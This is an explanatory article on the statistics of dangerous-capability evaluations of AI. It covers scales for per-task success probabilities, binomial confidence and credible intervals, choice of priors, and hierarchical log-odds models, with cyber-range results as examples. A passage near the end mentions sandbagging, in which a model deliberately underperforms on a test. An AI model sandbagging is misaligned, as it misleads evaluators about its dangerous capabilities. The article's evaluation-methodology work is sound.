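# Choosing a scale for per-task success probabilities in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

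## What is being estimated, and the scales it can be stated on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through laboratory biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests as a key component of AI companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

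Much of the evidence from such tests is a count. The evaluator runs a model on a task until it succeeds or hits a limit, scores the run as a success or a failure, and repeats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 out of 12.

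Turning a count of successes into a statement about risk requires choosing a scale. Percentages are the obvious choice, but statisticians usually fit their models on a different scale, and people who study rare events or attackers' budgets prefer still others. The choice affects how uncertain a result looks and which of two improvements looks bigger.

### One attempt, under stated conditions

An attempt is one complete run of a model on a task. The success rate is the observed share of attempts that succeeded. The success probability, p, is the unknown chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is the share that would succeed over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions. It usually lies strictly between 0 and 1 because language models produce different outputs each time they run. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and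 colleagues (2024) score each attempt as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of p. "Unbiased" means that the estimate would be right on average if the whole test were repeated many times, though any one estimate from ten attempts can still be far from p.

The value of p depends on the conditions of the attempt. Evaluators often cap the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of the six longest tasks in one suite under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. p also depends on the version of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, with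 a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) succeeded 6 times in 10. With only ten attempts, that difference could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack 3 times in 10, which the earlier one had never done.

A full statement of "the probability that the model succeeds at this task" names the model version, the tools, the prompt, the budget and the state of the safeguards. (AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs.) McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report most of these, along with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. AISI attaches conditions to its estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that would take a human expert 16 minutes. The test must use AISI's set-up and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and the task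 must resemble those in AISI's suite.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with p. One is the evaluator's uncertainty about p. Someone who has seen only a handful of attempts doesn't know p, and Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty with a posterior distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p given the data. A bare "30% probability" could therefore mean that the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, or that there is a 30% chance that it succeeds in more than half of them.

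The other quantity is the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits a bound that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for a task testing skills that a model would need to spread on its own. The bound puts the chance that one complete trial succeeds below 1 in 2,700. The paper notes that Phuong and colleagues give no guarantee for a campaign of attempts. If an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts, each with exactly a 1 in 2,700 chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 1/2700)^1000, or about 31%.

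Also, p is specific to a single task. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction for sets of questions, between accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations.

The numbers from here on come from an invented evaluation in which one model makes 50 attempts at each of three cyber tasks, with the same tools, prompt and token budget throughout. It succeeds 0 times at task A, 2 times at task B and 48 times at task C, so its success rates are 0%, 4% and 96%. The three values of p are still unknown, and we would use intervals to estimate how far each might lie from its rate.

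Results often bunch at the two ends like this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. The scales also differ most from one another at the ends.

### The scales

Probability runs from 0 to 1. The case for using it is that readers understand it without training and that it converts directly into expected counts. At p = 0.04, for example, a thousand attempts yield 40 successes on average. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that sets cyber challenges for AI models, accepts that success rates are easy to understand in general communication but warns against relying on them alone to assess risk.

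Odds are p / (1 − p), the expected number of successes per failure. Task B's success rate corresponds to odds of 2 to 48, about 0.042, and task C's to odds of 24. Odds have no upper limit. Evaluators mostly use them to calculate log-odds.

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and swapping success for failure only flips the sign, so task B's rate becomes −3.18 and task C's becomes +3.18. The case for log-odds comes from regression, where a statistical model adds up effects (this AI model is stronger, that task is harder) and the total can be any number. Any total on the log-odds scale converts back to a valid probability, whereas adding percentages can give 110%.

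Log probability, log p, counts orders of magnitude in base 10, so 0.0001 becomes −4. In base 2 with the sign reversed, it counts bits, and each extra bit halves p. The log scale keeps one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand clearly apart, whereas both are close to zero as percentages. It also suits tasks made of successive steps, because the conditional probabilities of the steps multiply and their logarithms add. For example, four steps that each have a 10% chance of success, given success at the one before, contribute −1 each in base 10, for a total of −4.

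Højmark and colleagues examine a method that estimates p by adding up bits. A human expert looks through the model's proposed next moves, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and picks the first that seems to help. Picking the i-th move adds log2(i(i + 1)) bits, and the total converts back into an estimate of p. The estimates were far too low on their test tasks because even picking the top-ranked move adds a full bit, which halves the estimate regardless of how many other moves would have worked. The error comes from the number of bits assigned to each rank, so a different choice of logarithm would not have fixed it.

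The complementary log-log scale is log(−log(1 − p)), again with natural logarithms. Repeated attempts show why this formula is useful. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and its logarithm is k log(1 − p). Reversing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives log k + log(−log(1 − p)). Making ten attempts instead of one therefore adds log 10, about 2.30, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.01, the value on this scale is −4.60. Adding 2.30 gives −2.30, which converts back to 9.6%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts.

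This scale suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, because extra attempts enter the regression as an added term. The main concern is the assumption that attempts are independent. As Irregular points out, a failed attack on a live system can alert the defenders or close off the route, which changes p for the next attempt.

Machine-learning researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts Pass@k. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing it with a direct estimate for each question and a credible interval (a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability). On simulated data and competition mathematics, this gave steadier rankings of models from fewer samples. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but someone asking what a persistent attacker could achieve still needs Pass@k.

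| p | Odds | Log-odds | log10 p | Bits | Complementary log-log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −4.00 | 13.29 | −9.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −4.60 | −2.00 | 6.64 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −2.20 | −1.00 | 3.32 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | −0.004 | 0.014 | 1.53 |

When p is below about 10%, log-odds and the complementary log-log scale nearly coincide, and both are close to the natural logarithm of p, because 1 − p is close to 1. The scales diverge when p is near 1. Task A's raw success rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so an evaluator who wants to put task A on any of the logarithmic scales needs a different estimate of p.

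### How the scales stretch differences

Raising a success probability from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases them by only 0.04. Raising it from 98% to 99% increases them by 0.70 again, because halving a small failure rate changes the log-odds about as much as doubling a small success rate. A small change in the probability p changes the log-odds by about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as much, which is 4 times at 50% and about 101 times at 1%.

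Log probability stretches only the bottom of the probability range. The same three steps measure 1 bit, 0.03 bits and 0.015 bits. On the complementary log-log scale they measure 0.70, 0.03 and 0.16, so that scale also stretches the top, but much less than log-odds do. A plot of a model's progress from 98% to 99% will therefore show a large jump or almost no change, depending on the axis.

### What survives a change of scale

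Every scale here except bits preserves order, so if p is higher for task C than for task B, its odds and log-odds are too. Bits reverse the order because their sign is reversed. Percentiles can therefore be converted directly between scales. Converting the median of the posterior distribution for the log-odds back to a probability gives the median for p. The same is true of the 5th and 95th percentiles, except that converting to or from bits swaps them.

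The probability of exceeding a threshold also stays the same when the threshold is converted to another scale. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who sets a danger threshold at 25% correct, and argue that single estimates of 24.9% and 25.1% give no sensible basis for treating one model as harmless and the other as risky. They want a probabilistic criterion, and the posterior probability that p exceeds 25% is one. It equals the posterior probability that the log-odds exceed −1.10.

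The mean depends on the scale used for averaging. Suppose that p is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The mean probability is 25.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 9.1%, and doing the same with the logarithms of p gives 7.1%. Each is a correct calculation of a different quantity, and only the first is the expected number of successes per attempt.

The choice of scale can even change which of two estimates looks less certain. With 50 attempts per task, the standard error is about 7.1 percentage points for a task with 25 successes and about 2.8 for a task with 2. The usual approximation for the log-odds scale divides each standard error by p(1 − p), where p is the observed success rate, which gives 0.28 for the first task and 0.72 for the second. The order of interval widths can reverse too. A range from 1% to 4% is 3 percentage points wide and a range from 40% to 60% is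 20, but their widths in log-odds are 1.42 and 0.81.

A highest-density interval is the shortest interval that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability, so it depends on the scale used to measure length. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, every interval of length 0.95 holds 95% of the probability, and none is uniquely the shortest. On the log-odds scale, the same beliefs form a peak centred on 50%, and the one shortest interval runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. An interval between fixed percentiles of the posterior does not depend on the scale.

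The points above apply to converting a finished posterior to another scale. Rerunning the analysis on another scale is different, because software defaults usually change with the scale. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), the default prior (the distribution that represents belief before seeing the data) for a group's average performance is centred on log-odds of 0, or 50%, and puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. This seems harmless for an ordinary benchmark, but for a group of tasks like A and B it builds in a strong assumption that success is more common than the counts suggest.

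### Fitting, reporting and counting harm

An evaluator chooses a scale three times, and the choices need not match. The first is the scale on which the statistical model adds up its effects. Luettgau and colleagues use the usual form, logit(p) = β0 + β1X1 + … + βkXk, where each X describes something about the attempt and each β is the size of its effect. The logit, which relates p to the sum, is the link function. They fit the model on log-odds but report results as probabilities, such as a coding score of 0.47 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.49. *Knowing When to Stop* likewise sets its group-level prior on log-odds and reports the average of the items' success probabilities.

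The choice of reporting scale depends on how readers will interpret the numbers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, reports risk ratios (one group's success probability divided by the other's) for completed tasks and odds ratios for how far participants got through each procedure. The two ratios nearly agree when successes are rare. An increase from 1% to 2% gives a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. An increase from 40% to 80% also gives a risk ratio of 2, but the odds ratio is 6, which a reader could mistake for a sixfold increase in the chance of success.

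Which scale best reflects harm depends on the threat, and a goodness-of-fit test cannot determine it. If attackers make a fixed number of attempts and each success does the same damage, expected harm is proportional to p, so a rise from 1% to 2% adds as much harm as a rise from 50% to 51%. If attackers retry until they succeed, they need 1/p attempts on average. The first rise then cuts the expected number of attempts from 100 to 50, and the second cuts it from 2 to 1.96, which is the reasoning behind Irregular's proposal to report the expected cost per success. A spy who has only one chance at a well-guarded target may be willing to try at a 99% chance of success but not at 96%.

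An evaluator can fit on log-odds, report a percentage and count harm in dollars in the same analysis. When changing scales, the evaluator has to convert each plausible value of p before averaging, because converting an average taken on the old scale generally gives the wrong number.

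## Putting an interval on one task's success probability

Task B's success rate is 4%, but many values of p could have produced 2 successes in 50 attempts. An interval gives the range of plausible values, but Luettgau and colleagues observe that most evaluation reports contain only point estimates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

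The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure designed to produce a range containing the true p in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. The actual percentage is the procedure's coverage, which can be well below the nominal 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread a confidence interval as a credible interval, which would contain p with 95% probability given the data and a prior.

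Every interval below assumes that the 50 attempts are independent and share a single p. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count for any value of p. The assumption fails if, for example, the evaluator improves the prompt after the twentieth attempt or a network fault spoils a batch of attempts.

### The textbook interval

The 95% interval taught in introductory textbooks, called the Wald interval, is r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the success rate over n attempts and √(r(1 − r)/n) is its standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

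For task B the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The upper end is also too low, so cutting the interval off at zero would not be enough. The interval excludes 10%, but the data are only weak evidence against that value, because a task with p = 10% yields two or fewer successes in 50 attempts about 11% of the time. Task C has the mirror-image problem, with an interval from 90.6% to 101.4%. A formula from Bowyer and colleagues implies that, with 50 attempts, the lower end is negative for any nonzero success rate below about 7.1%, which means one to three successes.

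The interval does worse on task A because, with no successes, r and the standard error are both 0 and the interval has no width. This outcome is common when p is small. If p is 4%, 50 attempts produce no successes 13% of the time, and the interval misses p each time. Coverage is therefore at most 87% at p = 4%, and at most 64% at p = 2%.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If all fifty attempts failed, every new sample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval can also collapse to a single point. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes this problem for all-zero samples in general.

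### The same calculation on log-odds

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors also works on log-odds. Task B's estimated log-odds are log(2/48) = −3.18, and the standard error is √(1/successes + 1/failures) = √(1/2 + 1/48) = 0.72. The interval on log-odds therefore runs from −4.59 to −1.76. Converting each end L back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−L) gives 1.0% to 14.6%.

The converted interval stays between 0 and 1 but is lopsided, extending 3 percentage points below the success rate and nearly 11 above it. The interval is symmetric on the log-odds scale, so its endpoints are the estimated odds divided and multiplied by the same factor, about 4.1. When the odds are small, multiplying them by 4.1 changes the probability much more than dividing them by 4.1 does.

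The interval is lopsided because sampling error depends on the true proportion. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains that the error is smaller for proportions near 0 or 1 than for those in the middle. A task with p = 12% produces a wider spread of counts than a task with p = 1%, so a count of 2 can come from a p further above the observed rate than below it.

The method fails for task A because zero has no logarithm and the standard error contains 1/0. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, making them 0.5 and 50.5. The estimate is then −4.62, with a standard error of 1.42, and the interval converts back to 0.06% to 13.8%.

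That interval is somewhat suspect. Its lower end is above zero, although fifty failures are no evidence against very small values of p. With zero successes, the interval also depends heavily on the amount added, which is a half by convention. Adding one success and one failure gives 0.3% to 12.4%, while adding a twentieth of each raises the upper end to 87%.

### Three better intervals

Both methods so far estimate the standard error from the observed success rate and then treat it as known. The Wilson interval avoids this step. For each candidate value of p, the evaluator calculates the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps the candidate if the success rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives

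(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where x is the number of successes and z is 1.96. For task B the result is 1.1% to 13.5%. At 13.5% the implied standard error is 4.8 points, and the observed 4% lies exactly 1.96 of them away.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. For task B, its upper end is 13.7%, the value of p at which two or fewer successes have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Its lower end is 0.5%, where two or more successes have a 2.5% chance. Coverage is at least 95% for every p, and usually higher because counts are whole numbers. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) notes that, for the same reason, no interval can have exactly 95% coverage for every p.

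The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose prior has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. Its ends are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior, except that the lower end is set to zero by convention when there are no successes. The log-odds repair adds the same halves, but the Jeffreys interval calculates the posterior exactly, so its upper end for task A is 4.9%, compared with 13.8% for the log-odds repair.

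| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald, on probability | 0% to 0% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 90.6% to 101.4% |
| Wald, on log-odds | undefined | 1.0% to 14.6% | 85.4% to 99.0% |
| Wald, on log-odds, halves added | 0.06% to 13.8% | 1.4% to 15.5% | 84.5% to 98.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.5% to 13.7% | 86.3% to 99.5% |
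| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.9% | 0.8% to 12.2% | 87.8% to 99.2% |
| Rule of three (one-sided) | 0% to 6.0% | – | – |

For a single task, the choice of fitting scale matters mainly if the evaluator uses the Wald interval, which changes with the scale on which it is computed. Computing a Wilson, Clopper–Pearson or Jeffreys interval on log-odds and converting the endpoints back to probabilities gives the same numbers as in the table.

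Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, compared these methods and recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. For larger samples they preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, which applies the Wald formula at Wilson's centre. Clopper–Pearson is a little wide for everyday use, but it seems a reasonable choice when someone will rely on the upper end as a safety claim, because an upper end that is too low is then a worse mistake than one that is too high.

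Ten attempts give a wide interval on a task's success probability. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated attack, which gives Wilson intervals of 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%.

### Zero successes and the rule of three

If a task has no successes in n attempts, the upper 95% bound on its success probability p can be approximated without software. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, that is close to −log(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, since −log(0.05) is 2.996. For task A, the approximation gives 6.0% and the exact calculation gives 5.8%.

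The 7.1% in the Clopper–Pearson row is higher than the one-sided bound because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. *Scoring What Matters* gives the interval's upper end as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is roughly 3.7/n. Both bounds are correct, but they differ by more than a percentage point, so a report that gives "the 95% upper bound" after zero successes should specify which one it is. The one-sided bound suits an evaluator who only wants to know how large p could be.

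The rule also gives a lower bound on p when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest range, which puts the lower 95% bound at about 78% (the shortcut gives 75%), so this record doesn't establish that the model succeeds 95% of the time.

The bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. An evaluator needs about 300 straight failures to get it down to 1%, and about 3,000 to get it down to 0.1%.

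### What "no prior information" means

A credible interval needs a prior, and an evaluator who wants the interval to depend mainly on the data will look for a prior that adds as little information as possible. Three candidates are in common use. All three are beta distributions, which make the arithmetic simple because the prior has the same effect as adding equal numbers of successes and failures to the observed counts.

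A flat prior on p treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. Bowyer and colleagues use this prior throughout. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure, and a flat prior on log-odds adds nothing.

After 2 successes in 50 attempts, the choice of prior makes a modest difference. The 95% intervals are 1.2% to 13.5% for the flat prior on p, 0.8% to 12.2% for Jeffreys, and 0.5% to 10.9% for the flat prior on log-odds. The posterior means are 5.8%, 4.9% and 4.0%, respectively.

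After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the choice matters much more, and the flat prior on log-odds gives no usable answer. Log-odds have no lower limit, so this prior places unlimited weight on values of p that are practically zero. A single success would rule those values out, but 50 failures are almost certain if p is that small, so the weight remains and the posterior is not a proper probability distribution. An evaluator can force an answer by limiting the log-odds to a finite range, but the answer then depends on the limits.

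| Prior | Posterior mean after 0 of 50 | 97.5th percentile | Posterior chance that p exceeds 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat on p | 1.9% | 7.0% | 60% |
| Jeffreys | 1.0% | 4.9% | 31% |
| Flat on log-odds from −10 to 10 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Flat on log-odds from −20 to 20 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4% |

All four rows use the same fifty failures. Depending on the prior, someone could report a 60% or a 4% probability that p exceeds 1%, and could call either prior uninformative.

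A prior can be flat on only one scale at a time. A flat prior on p gives the range from 0% to 1% the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, so it assigns a 99% probability to p being above 1%. That is a strong assumption about a difficult cyberattack that no earlier model has completed. A flat prior on log-odds gives the range from 0.1% to 1% about the same weight as the range from 1% to 9%. It suits someone who is unsure of p's order of magnitude, but it needs bounds, and the data don't determine them.

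The Jeffreys prior avoids the dependence on scale. Harold Jeffreys proposed setting the prior density in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown. For a success probability p, the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Applying the rule on the log-odds scale and converting back gives the same prior, so two evaluators who start on different scales will agree. They still start with an opinion about p, since the prior puts about 94% of its weight on values above 1%.

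An informative prior, built from what the evaluator already believes about the task, could do better than any of these. Bowyer and colleagues decline to use one because its benefits depend on those beliefs being accurate and critics can call the choice arbitrary. Hierarchical models avoid part of this objection by learning the prior from other tasks. For a single task with no successes, it seems best to name the prior and show the result under at least one other. If the conclusion changes with the prior, fifty attempts were too few to settle the question.

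### The dispute over error bars

Statisticians knew the Wald interval's faults long before language models existed. In 2001, Brown and colleagues called the textbook advice on when it is safe to use "misleading and defective". The interval still came into AI evaluation, partly through a paper written mainly to get people to report uncertainty at all.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), at Anthropic, noted that the field habitually put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. Miller treated a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and on that basis recommended calculating the standard error from the central limit theorem, printing it under each score, and using 1.96 standard errors either side of the score for a 95% interval. Most of the worked examples have thousands of questions, and Miller describes the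 theorem as applicable when the number of questions is large.

Bowyer and colleagues argued the following year that newer benchmarks are often too small for this. Specialised tests are costly to build and may have only tens of questions. To measure the effect, they simulated evaluations in which they knew the true p. They drew 100 values of p evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each value, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). They computed intervals by several methods on each of the 80,000 datasets and counted how often the intervals contained the true p.

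With 100 results, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained p only 92.5% of the time. Both it and the bootstrap did worse with fewer results. The Wilson interval and the credible interval from a flat prior on p had coverage close to 95% at every sample size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some CLT intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 1.

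The simulation somewhat favours the credible interval because it drew p from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. When the two match, average coverage is guaranteed to equal the nominal level. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with p drawn from other distributions. The credible intervals were then too wide on small samples, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT intervals.

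The design also makes the CLT interval look better than it would in many dangerous-capability evaluations. Because p is spread evenly, only a tenth of the simulated tasks have a success probability below 5% or above 95%, where the method fails most. Arawjo ran a simulation in September 2026 that includes a larger share of extreme probabilities. It uses twelve values of p from 2% to 98%, seven of which are either at most 10% or at least 90%.

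| Method | Average coverage, 15 results | Average coverage, 50 results | Lowest coverage in any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 94.7% | 89.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

When Arawjo drew samples of 50 from real benchmark results instead, the Wald interval did less badly, with coverage of 92.9% against Wilson's 95.8%. How badly it does depends on how often success rates fall near 0 or 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the Wald interval, and reports that Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89%, with 11 observations and p at 95%. It describes the choice among the remaining methods as largely a matter of preference.

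Arawjo's paper is the nearest thing to a reply to Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo agrees with them about a single success probability but disagrees with their method for comparing two models on the same questions. For a single probability, Arawjo recommends Wilson over Jeffreys for consistency, because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and Arawjo preferred a frequentist method here, which needs no prior. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) lists Miller's formulas as the standard large-sample approach and includes the small-sample warning.

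Miller's advice and the criticism are compatible if "large" means large enough for the CLT to be safe, but nobody has a good general rule for how large that is. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a cut-off because the sample size needed depends on p. They argue that the better methods take one line of code and do no worse on large samples, so an evaluator has no reason to check whether a sample is large enough.

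*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) partly defends the Wald interval. It proposes judging the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion. A margin of 5 points is useful around 50% but nearly useless around 4%. If evaluators require a margin of at most half of p, they need so many attempts that the Wald interval performs about as well as the others. Estimating a p of 4% that precisely takes about 370 attempts, so evaluators who make only ten or fifty should use Wilson, Clopper–Pearson or Jeffreys.

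### What the interval leaves out

These intervals account only for sampling error from a finite number of attempts. The total uncertainty about a dangerous capability is usually larger.

Better prompting or tools can raise p. If a token limit stops the model just before the final step of an attack, an evaluator could record 5,000 failures, and the rule of three would put p below 0.06%. That bound would be valid only for attempts under that limit. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would cause the same problem. Luettgau and colleagues treat such test conditions as separate effects that a statistical model can estimate, but only if the evaluator has varied them. More attempts under the same conditions narrow the interval but don't make it more relevant to a better-equipped attacker.

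Grading mistakes matter most when successes are rare. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, a model that can never do the task will still appear to succeed at least twice in fifty attempts about 26% of the time, so task B's result could be entirely spurious. A grader can also miss real successes, which makes zero recorded successes weaker evidence that the success probability is low. If it misses one success in five, task A's upper bound rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

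Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader. Arawjo warns that high agreement with human graders does not make it safe to run statistics on the raw grades. Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the same attempts, estimate the automated grader's bias from that sample, and correct both the estimated success probability and its interval. When a small set of results has only a few recorded successes, people can read all of those successes.

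Fifty attempts at task B narrow the interval for task B, but they don't show how success varies across the attacks that the task is supposed to represent. Miller splits the variance in an average score into a part from variation between attempts at the same question and a part from the choice of questions. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, answering each question many times removes at most two-thirds of the variance, and only more questions can reduce the rest. An evaluator who had stopped after tasks A and B would have had two fairly narrow intervals near zero and no evidence that the same model succeeds at task C almost every time.

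## Fitting many tasks and models together on the log-odds scale

Estimating each task's success probability separately ignores information from the other tasks. If a new AI model beats its predecessor at twenty cyber tasks, it will probably do better at the twenty-first too, even if the evaluator can run only five attempts at that task. To use this information, evaluators fit one regression to all the results, in which a few shared quantities, such as each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty, determine every success probability.

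### Adding up ability and difficulty

A common form of the regression is

log-odds of success = a − d + u

where a is the AI model's ability, d is the average difficulty of that category of task, and u is a task effect, which is positive if the task is easier than its category's average. The evaluator treats the task effects as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates its standard deviation from the results. Psychometricians score exams with models of this type, under the name item-response theory.

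Suppose the model in the invented evaluation has an ability of 1, cyber tasks have an average difficulty of 3, and task B has a task effect of −1.18. The model's log-odds of success on task B are 1 − 3 − 1.18 = −3.18, which corresponds to the 4% from before. A successor has never attempted task B, but its ability is estimated from other tasks to be 2.5. Its predicted log-odds on task B are 2.5 − 3 − 1.18 = −1.68. Since e^1.68 is 5.37, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + 5.37), or about 16%. The same gain in ability raises the log-odds on task C from 3.18 to 4.68, and the probability from 96% to 99%.

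These predictions could still be wrong, because the regression assumes that the successor's advantage is 1.5 log-odds on every task. A successor trained mainly to write exploits might improve a lot at task B and not at all at task C. An evaluator can add terms that let the advantage vary by task category, but estimating each extra term requires data.

### HiBayES

A hierarchical model estimates a value for each group together with the average and spread across groups. Each group's estimate moves towards the average, and it moves further if the group has few results or if the groups resemble one another. Statisticians call this partial pooling. HiBayES, AISI's framework for fitting such models, comes with software and three worked examples.

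Luettgau and colleagues' first example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution with that domain's success probability, and the log-odds of the two probabilities come from a shared normal distribution. The prior for that distribution's mean is centred on log-odds of 0, and the prior for its standard deviation puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. The estimated success probabilities were 84% for reasoning and 47% for coding. Luettgau and colleagues contrast this method with a paired t-test, which requires equal numbers of questions in the two domains. The paired t-test is a rather weak comparison, because the two sets of questions aren't paired and an ordinary two-sample test accepts groups of different sizes.

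The prior on the standard deviation deserves more attention because it can change the estimates substantially when there are few results. Under this prior, domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, but these two differ by 1.8. With two groups this far apart, the prior pulls the estimates together about as much as reversing seven results in each group would. That effect is negligible among 1,257 coding questions, but if an evaluator applied the same settings to tasks B and C alone, with 50 attempts each, the estimates would move from 4% and 96% to about 18% and 82%.

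The second example adds levels, with an overall ability for each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, domain scores that vary around that ability, and benchmark scores that vary around the domain scores. GPT-4o did better on two of the four benchmarks. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, its interval ran from 47% to 53%, compared with 34% to 40% for Claude. Simple t-tests showed the same two differences, which is unsurprising with hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark.

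The third example is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It covers four AI models, run at up to four levels of reasoning effort, on the agent benchmark GAIA, whose tasks have three levels of difficulty. The log-odds of success are the sum of effects for the model, the difficulty level, the task and the reasoning effort. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and it helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

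Luettgau and colleagues plot performance in the first two examples as probabilities and the reasoning effects in the third as log-odds. This is sensible because an effect on log-odds has no single equivalent in percentage points. An effect of 0.5 raises a success probability from 4% to 6.4%, or from 50% to 62%. Readers who want to know how extra reasoning changes the risk need the effect converted at a stated starting probability.

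### Tasks that a model always or never solves

On most GAIA tasks, either all ten attempts pass or all ten fail. A binomial model in which every task in a category has the same success probability can't produce this pattern. If that probability were 30%, ten attempts would all fail 2.8% of the time and all succeed about once in 170,000 times. Adding task effects lets the probability differ between tasks, but an AI model can also do well on a task that another model of similar ability does badly on.

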